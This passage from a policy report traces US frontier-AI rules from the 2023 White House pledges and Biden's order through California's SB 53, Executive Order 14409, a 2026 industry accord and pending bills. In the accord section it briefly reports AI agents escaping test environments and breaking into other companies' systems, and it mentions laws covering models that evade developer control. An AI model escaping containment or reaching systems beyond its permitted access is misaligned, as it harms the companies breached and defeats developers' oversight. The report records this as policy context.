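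RAND most plausibly influenced the parts of section 4.2 that are missing from the pledges and that RAND witnesses had publicly proposed, such as the compute threshold. Cruz didn't claim that RAND had helped with the pledges. RAND may therefore have supplied much of the reporting system, while the topics of the tests that companies had to report on may have come from the pledges or from a draft that the pledges were based on. RAND's staff could also have copied the topics from the pledges, which were public from July 21.

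Cruz is less reliable on the order than on RAND's statements. He presented section 4 as a plan to control speech and wrote that it would let officials monitor every company developing, or even considering, an AI model. But the reporting duty covers only dual-use foundation models and large computing clusters, and the interim list contains nothing about political opinions or misinformation.

The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) summarizes Cruz's five requests to RAND, including one for a list of its meetings with federal employees between June 1 and November 1, 2023. That period includes the last weeks of negotiation over the July pledges and the drafting of the order, so the list could have shown whether RAND had access to officials during both. Cruz set a deadline of September 27, 2024, but RAND doesn't appear to have published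 a reply.

### The money and personal ties

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave RAND $16 million in 2023. The first gift, $5.5 million, was for a technology policy training program and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. The second, $10.5 million, came in October 2023, the month Biden signed the order, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

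Matheny could decide how to spend both gifts. Open Philanthropy lists the uses he chose for the second: the training program, RAND's graduate school, a center for research on China, and a fund for research to inform policymakers. The list doesn't include work on the order. The research fund could have supported related work, but there is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy paid for RAND's drafts or asked for them.

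Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Cruz was wrong to call Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, but Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

Matheny had a more direct tie to Anthropic. He served on the five-member trust that oversees the company, and Cruz cited Anthropic's September 2023 announcement about that trust. The head of RAND therefore had a formal role at one of the July signatories around the time RAND was helping with rules for such companies. That is a potential conflict of interest, whether or not it affected RAND's advice.

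Matheny and Buchanan also knew each other well. In his April 2023 testimony, Matheny mentioned having worked at the National Security Council and the White House science office. The Washington Examiner obtained government documents showing that he hired Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology while he was at the White House, between March 2021 and June 2022. Matheny had been the center's founding director, and Open Philanthropy provided almost all of its funding.

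Buchanan came to the White House under a law that lets the government borrow experts from universities and think tanks. Georgetown continued to pay him, and the government reimbursed the university each month. By mid-2023, Matheny was running RAND, and Buchanan, whom he had hired, was the President's special advisor on AI. That connection helps explain how RAND could get its ideas to the White House.

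However, having access doesn't mean having control. The Washington Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. Its main example of a policy that Buchanan shaped and Anthropic supported is the restriction on chip exports to China, not the order. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had obeyed the law and the ethics rules and took direction only from Biden and his senior aides.

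### Did the companies write their own rules?

Cruz argued that the order would protect established AI companies. In a separate series of letters in 2024, he claimed that large companies were influencing Biden's AI policy "from the inside". Others had already raised similar concerns. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's philanthropic initiative had indirectly paid the salary of an official in the White House science office.

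Critics can also point to the jobs officials took afterwards, though these don't show what anyone intended in 2023. According to Pirate Wires, a technology news and opinion site, most of Biden's top AI officials went to universities and think tanks, but some joined the industry. Buchanan returned to academic work and told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that he also did some advising for Anthropic and other companies.

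The charge has some substance. The companies helped write the pledges, and if the order's drafters took their interim list from them, the companies had helped choose the subjects they would later have to report on. OpenAI, at least, had already published work on those subjects. Officials also depended on the companies for technical knowledge. Buchanan told The Cipher Brief how much he valued that knowledge, and at the signing ceremony Biden thanked the businesses present "for educating us". The order also left out the pledges on bounties and public model reports, which would have let outsiders see more of the companies' weaknesses.

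The order included duties the companies hadn't offered to take on, such as reporting large computing clusters and complying with the planned rules on foreign cloud customers. This is the best argument against the view that the companies wrote their own rules, since they would have been unlikely to add these duties.

The order's high training threshold spared most smaller developers from reporting, and BIS expected little paperwork even for the companies that had to report. A large company might accept new duties if they hurt its smaller rivals more, and Cruz suspected something like this, but companies with that aim would have wanted a much lower threshold and much more paperwork.

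Those who make this charge also treat AI companies, a donor and a think tank as if they had the same interests. The evidence about section 4 concerns RAND, and no public document appears to show that a company drafted any of that section. RAND's witnesses had asked for more than the companies had pledged, and several duties the companies hadn't volunteered resemble RAND's proposals, which makes it less likely that the industry was using RAND to weaken the order.

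A better-supported criticism is that a few people with similar views about the dangers of advanced AI, some of them linked by past jobs and the same donor, had privileged access to the drafting of section 4. Proposed regulations normally go out for public comment, as BIS's rule on quarterly reports did in 2024, but executive orders don't have to. People outside that group couldn't see RAND's drafts or object to them before Biden signed the order.

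## Did later rules take up the pledges after the order was revoked?

Parts of the pledges and the order appear in later rules, mainly in state law. California and New York laws use the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and require public reports on safety like those the companies had pledged. The federal government went back to voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 Trump invited developers to let the government test their models, and in September he and six companies signed an accord that partly overlaps with the pledges.

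### What the revocation ended and what it left standing

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), also known as Executive Order 14148, lists it among 78 revoked orders and memoranda. The text contains no reason specific to AI. In its opening section, Trump criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate rules.

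The revocation ended Biden's instructions to his departments, so the Secretary of Commerce no longer had to collect reports and NIST no longer had to finish its tasks under the order. It didn't automatically cancel what agencies had already done. Trump told the heads of two White House policy councils to review those actions and rescind, replace or amend them where appropriate. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he ordered a similar review for AI alone.

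The statutes behind the order also stayed in place. Biden had based the planned duties of cloud providers on a national emergency, and Trump told the Speaker of the House in March 2025 that it was still in effect. Trump could have revived those duties, or developers' reports under the Defense Production Act (DPA), with a new instruction.

The companies' pledges are not among the 78 items. The companies had intended to keep their pledges until regulation was in place. On that wording, the revocation prolonged the pledges, because it removed the federal measure closest to such regulation.

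It is much less clear that anyone still treated the pledges as being in effect. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, discusses them as a precedent from the Biden years. That is weak evidence, since a journalist has little reason to ask whether an old promise has lapsed. The government's conduct is slightly stronger evidence. It negotiated new testing agreements and a new accord, and there is no sign that it tried to hold the companies to their 2023 pledges.

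### The state laws on frontier models

Congress left states room to regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

That September, Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. He had vetoed an earlier bill by its author, Scott Wiener. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, after legislators agreed to amend it to be closer to California's law. The New York act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has since passed SB 315.

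The table sets the California and New York laws beside the two texts of 2023.

| | The pledges | The order | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Models more powerful than the industry frontier or the company's own best | 10²⁶ operations, as an interim figure | 10²⁶ operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The same two figures |
| Published safety reports | On each significant new model | None; reports go to the government | On each new model, plus a general safety framework | Similar to California's |
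| Incident reporting | A general promise to share information on risks | None | To the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are at risk | To the state within 72 hours |
| Outside audits | Testing by outside experts, but no audit | None | None, but large developers disclose their use of outside evaluators | None |

SB 53's 10²⁶ threshold very probably comes from the order. Wiener's earlier bill, which was vetoed, used the same number, and he introduced it about three months after Biden signed the order. SB 53 also specifies that fine-tuning counts toward the total, which the order left open. The revenue test is new. Under the order, a small company that trained a very large model would have had the same duties as Google.

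The dangers SB 53 covers are also closer to those in the order than to those in the pledges. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that evade their developers' control. These nearly match the three examples in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, whereas the red-teaming pledge leaves out nuclear weapons and evasion of control. Large developers must also summarize for the state the risks from models they use only internally. The order's reporting duty covered such models, but the pledge on public reports doesn't.

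The documents that developers must publish are closer to the pledges. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, including the model's intended uses. A large developer must also publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks and how it secures "unreleased model weights", a phrase that also appears in the companies' third pledge. Biden had asked for much of this information, but only for officials to read.

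Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework also faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The 2023 pledges largely lacked this kind of enforcement. The law doesn't, however, set the level of safety a company must reach.

Incident reporting in later rules draws little on the commitments or the order. The pledge to share information has no deadline or fixed recipient, and the order did not require a developer whose model had caused harm to report the event itself.

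Illinois went furthest on audits. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a wave of state laws requiring transparency plans, incident reports "and, in Illinois, safety audits". An audit is a bigger step than the outside testing the companies had pledged. California lawmakers dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, but by October 2026 the state had enacted a process for validating AI auditors.

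Legislators may have consciously drawn on the 2023 pledges. Wiener defended his vetoed bill in 2024 by arguing that it asked the largest developers only for safety testing they had repeatedly promised to do. The opening findings of SB 53 make a similar argument about publishing. They state that major developers voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them report consistently or in enough detail.

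Both passages treat voluntary promises as the starting point for law, but the White House pledges were not the only ones. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. SB 53's framework resembles that commitment more than the White House pledge of July 2023, which calls for reports on particular models. SB 53's report on each new model more likely derives from the White House pledge.

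The companies' clause about future regulation doesn't specify federal regulation, so a signatory could argue that SB 53 has now replaced its pledges on public reports and model weights. The argument would be weaker for the pledges on bounties and research on societal risks, which the law mostly doesn't cover.

### Federal resistance to the state laws

The Trump administration opposed much of this legislation. In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money.

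A Utah bill faced this pressure. Proposed by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, it combined the 10²⁶ threshold with public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. In February 2026, a White House office wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote, but it died in the Senate.

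### From the May draft to Executive Order 14409

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. The White House then changed course, and by May officials had drafted an order that would let the government examine such models before release.

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how that draft failed. The White House had invited the heads of the leading companies to a signing on May 21, but called it off about three hours beforehand, when some were already on planes. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning and reportedly passed on the industry's worry that a voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice and help China catch up. Trump told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead.

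Twelve days later, on June 2, Trump signed a revised version as Executive Order 14409. The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process, which would work roughly like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
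2. Officials assess the model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark, meaning a standard set of tests. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model is above the threshold.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
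5. The developer releases the model to everyone else when it chooses.

Under the text, the window is the 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners, which may come weeks before its public release. Officials could therefore have more warning than news reports and law firms suggest, since these often describe the window as 30 days before public release.

Section 3(c) rules out reading any of this as authority for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Frazier and Rozenshtein quote the same clause from the leaked May draft, so it was not a concession added in June. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the review in that draft as mandatory, but Frazier and Rozenshtein's account is more reliable on this point.

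| | The order of 2023 | The May 2026 draft | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Compulsory, under the DPA | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Which models | Mainly those above 10²⁶ operations | Those above a classified cyber threshold | The same as the draft |
| What the government gets | Reports on training, weights and tests | Access to the model for 90 days | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
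| Licensing | None | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The main change between May and June was therefore the length of the window, which was cut from 90 days to 30. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) notes a smaller change, the addition of a reference to NIST's director, which brought the agency into the work on the benchmark. According to media reports, Sacks dropped his opposition after the window was shortened.

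Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledge that ninety days would have been a real burden for companies racing each other. They also doubt whether the government's testers could have kept up, because developers had recently released six models within three months. They still think the burden would have been worth bearing, and call the draft about as modest as a federal intervention could be.

### A secret benchmark in place of a compute threshold

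Executive Order 14409 addresses the complaint that computation is a poor measure of danger, because the benchmark tests what a model can do. A small, efficient model with strong hacking skills would qualify.

The benchmark lacks two advantages of the old threshold. Developers can't apply the benchmark before training, and because the process is classified, they can't easily predict the result and the public can't check it.

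Nguyen, an AI specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, considers defining a covered model the hardest part of the scheme. In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, written with Ferren, he points out that a model may look unremarkable when tested alone but become a potent cyber tool once someone connects it to other software and real systems. A narrow definition would miss dangerous models, but a broad one would overwhelm the few people able to test them.

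A policy proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. It suggests that federally funded research centers do the testing and the NSA make the decision. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, because early access to a powerful model is a commercial advantage and officials could give it to companies they already know.

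The agencies had until August 1 to finish. On August 3, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported that the framework was ready, citing an official who gave no details. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others discussed it at the White House on August 4. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration still hadn't published it. Part of the threshold may never become public, because the order calls for a classified process.

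### Does it reach further than the 2023 order?

In *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client note published the day after the signing, the law firm Crowell & Moring calls the new order the most far-reaching federal venture into the AI market so far. The firm argues that Biden never encouraged developers to hand over the models themselves before selling them.

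The firm is right that officials learn more from access than from a report, but such access wasn't new in June 2026. The AI Safety Institute and its successor had already obtained it by agreement. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe the draft as extending that arrangement, mostly by adding coordination.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways a dangerous model could escape review: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the problem. The 2023 reporting duty also had gaps, but developers above the threshold couldn't lawfully refuse to answer. Executive Order 14409 provides for a closer examination of models than the 2023 order did, but only when their developers cooperate.

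The new process also covers fewer subjects. A model that could help someone grow a pathogen is covered only if it also has advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a shift from AI safety to AI security, meaning protection against threats such as cyberattacks. Like Biden's interim list, the new process omits bias.

Ferren expects the leading American developers to volunteer anyway, "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later". He is less confident that their participation will help for long, because other models may soon have the same cyber skills. The Congressional Research Service notes that participants might also be asked about their red-team results. Officials would then receive voluntarily some of the information that Biden had required by law.

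Developers have another reason to cooperate. On June 12, ten days after the signing, BIS directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. BIS, which had surveyed developers in 2024, used its power over exports this time. It apparently acted because another company had warned it about a loophole in the models' restrictions, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

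The directive was far more forceful than anything in section 4.2 of the 2023 order, and it came before the voluntary process existed. The Brennan Center reasonably concludes that developers could in theory release a model over the government's objections, but know they might suffer for it. Companies therefore have less freedom than "voluntary" suggests, and fewer clear rules than they would have had under Biden.

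### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, Trump signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day.

The companies agreed to four layers of control, which the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* sets out:

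- controls on each model during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, and the danger that a model might hack into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the auditors' reports.

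Sanger writes that the accord "closely echoed" the 2023 agreement, and in both, companies promised the White House that they would police themselves. Of the six companies that signed the accord, only xAI had not signed the 2023 pledges. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the original seven, did not sign the accord.

The accord differs from the pledges more in content than in form. The four layers include nothing on public reports, watermarks, bounties, bias or climate change. Under the accord, companies mostly promise information to their own directors, whereas under the pledges they promised it to users and outside researchers. The accord is stronger on organization, since the pledges never required a company to have anyone check its work, but it doesn't specify who the auditors should be or what they should test.

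Sanger adds that the companies agreed to embed outside experts in their development work, with the power to raise the alarm. The National Law Review and Crowell & Moring describe only an outside auditor or evaluator. The difference could matter a good deal, because an expert present throughout training may notice a problem months before an auditor who visits later.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, an arrangement much like the forum in the second pledge. Such meetings carry a legal risk in 2026. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development.

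Like the pledges, the accord has no penalties and no supervising agency. Trump called it "morally binding". In 2023, the White House presented the pledges as a first step towards binding obligations, but the accord suggests only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time".

Ben Buchanan, the former White House adviser, told Sanger that the administration had recognized in 2023 that pledges alone wouldn't be enough, "which is why President Biden followed up with an executive order". Sanger says Buchanan helped write the pledges, so this is direct testimony that they led to the order. It explains why Biden acted, but not where the wording of section 4.2 came from.

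Self-policing had also become harder to defend in the summer of 2026, when AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into other companies' systems. Sanger points out that developers discovered nearly all of these cases only afterwards. On October 4, Trump announced an interagency "Super Intelligence Force" to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about February 1, 2027.

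### The bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want to make parts of the pledges mandatory. The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with others on July 23, 2026. It covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the 2023 order.

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a bill that would place more duties on larger developers. The duties include model cards (short reports on a model's abilities and limits), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Model cards resemble the sixth pledge, and most of the other duties resemble requirements in the state laws.

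According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Neither 2023 text contained this power.

The main dispute is over what would happen to state laws. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan that would have overridden state rules for three years. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against the draft. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would leave in place state laws that are more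 protective.

Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to her changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would also require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI systems to help build new ones with little human involvement. Neither the pledges nor the order addresses that danger directly.

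Anthropic, which signed the pledges in 2023, has drafted its own AI safety bill. Developers that fall under it would have to check their models for serious dangers, make their safety plans public, issue reports on new models and tell the Commerce Department about major incidents, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer.

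Anthropic's 2023 promises included similar testing, public reports and use of outsiders. Anthropic would also limit the government's power to intervene. Only the Commerce Department could try to block a model, it would have to persuade a federal judge, and the danger would have to be imminent and very large. The bill would also override some state laws, so the company has both commercial and public-spirited reasons to want it.

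Smaller proposals take up pledges that most other rules leave out. A bill by Representative Deborah Ross would support the voluntary reporting of flaws in AI systems, which is close to the pledge on bounties. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a process led by NIST for testing and verifying models, which would give the agency a larger role than Biden gave it. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations of some models before deployment.

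No federal reporting duty appears to have replaced Biden's by the start of December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January will have to start again. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but not the two-thirds needed to override a veto. A law creating such a duty would therefore still need Trump's signature or many Republican votes.
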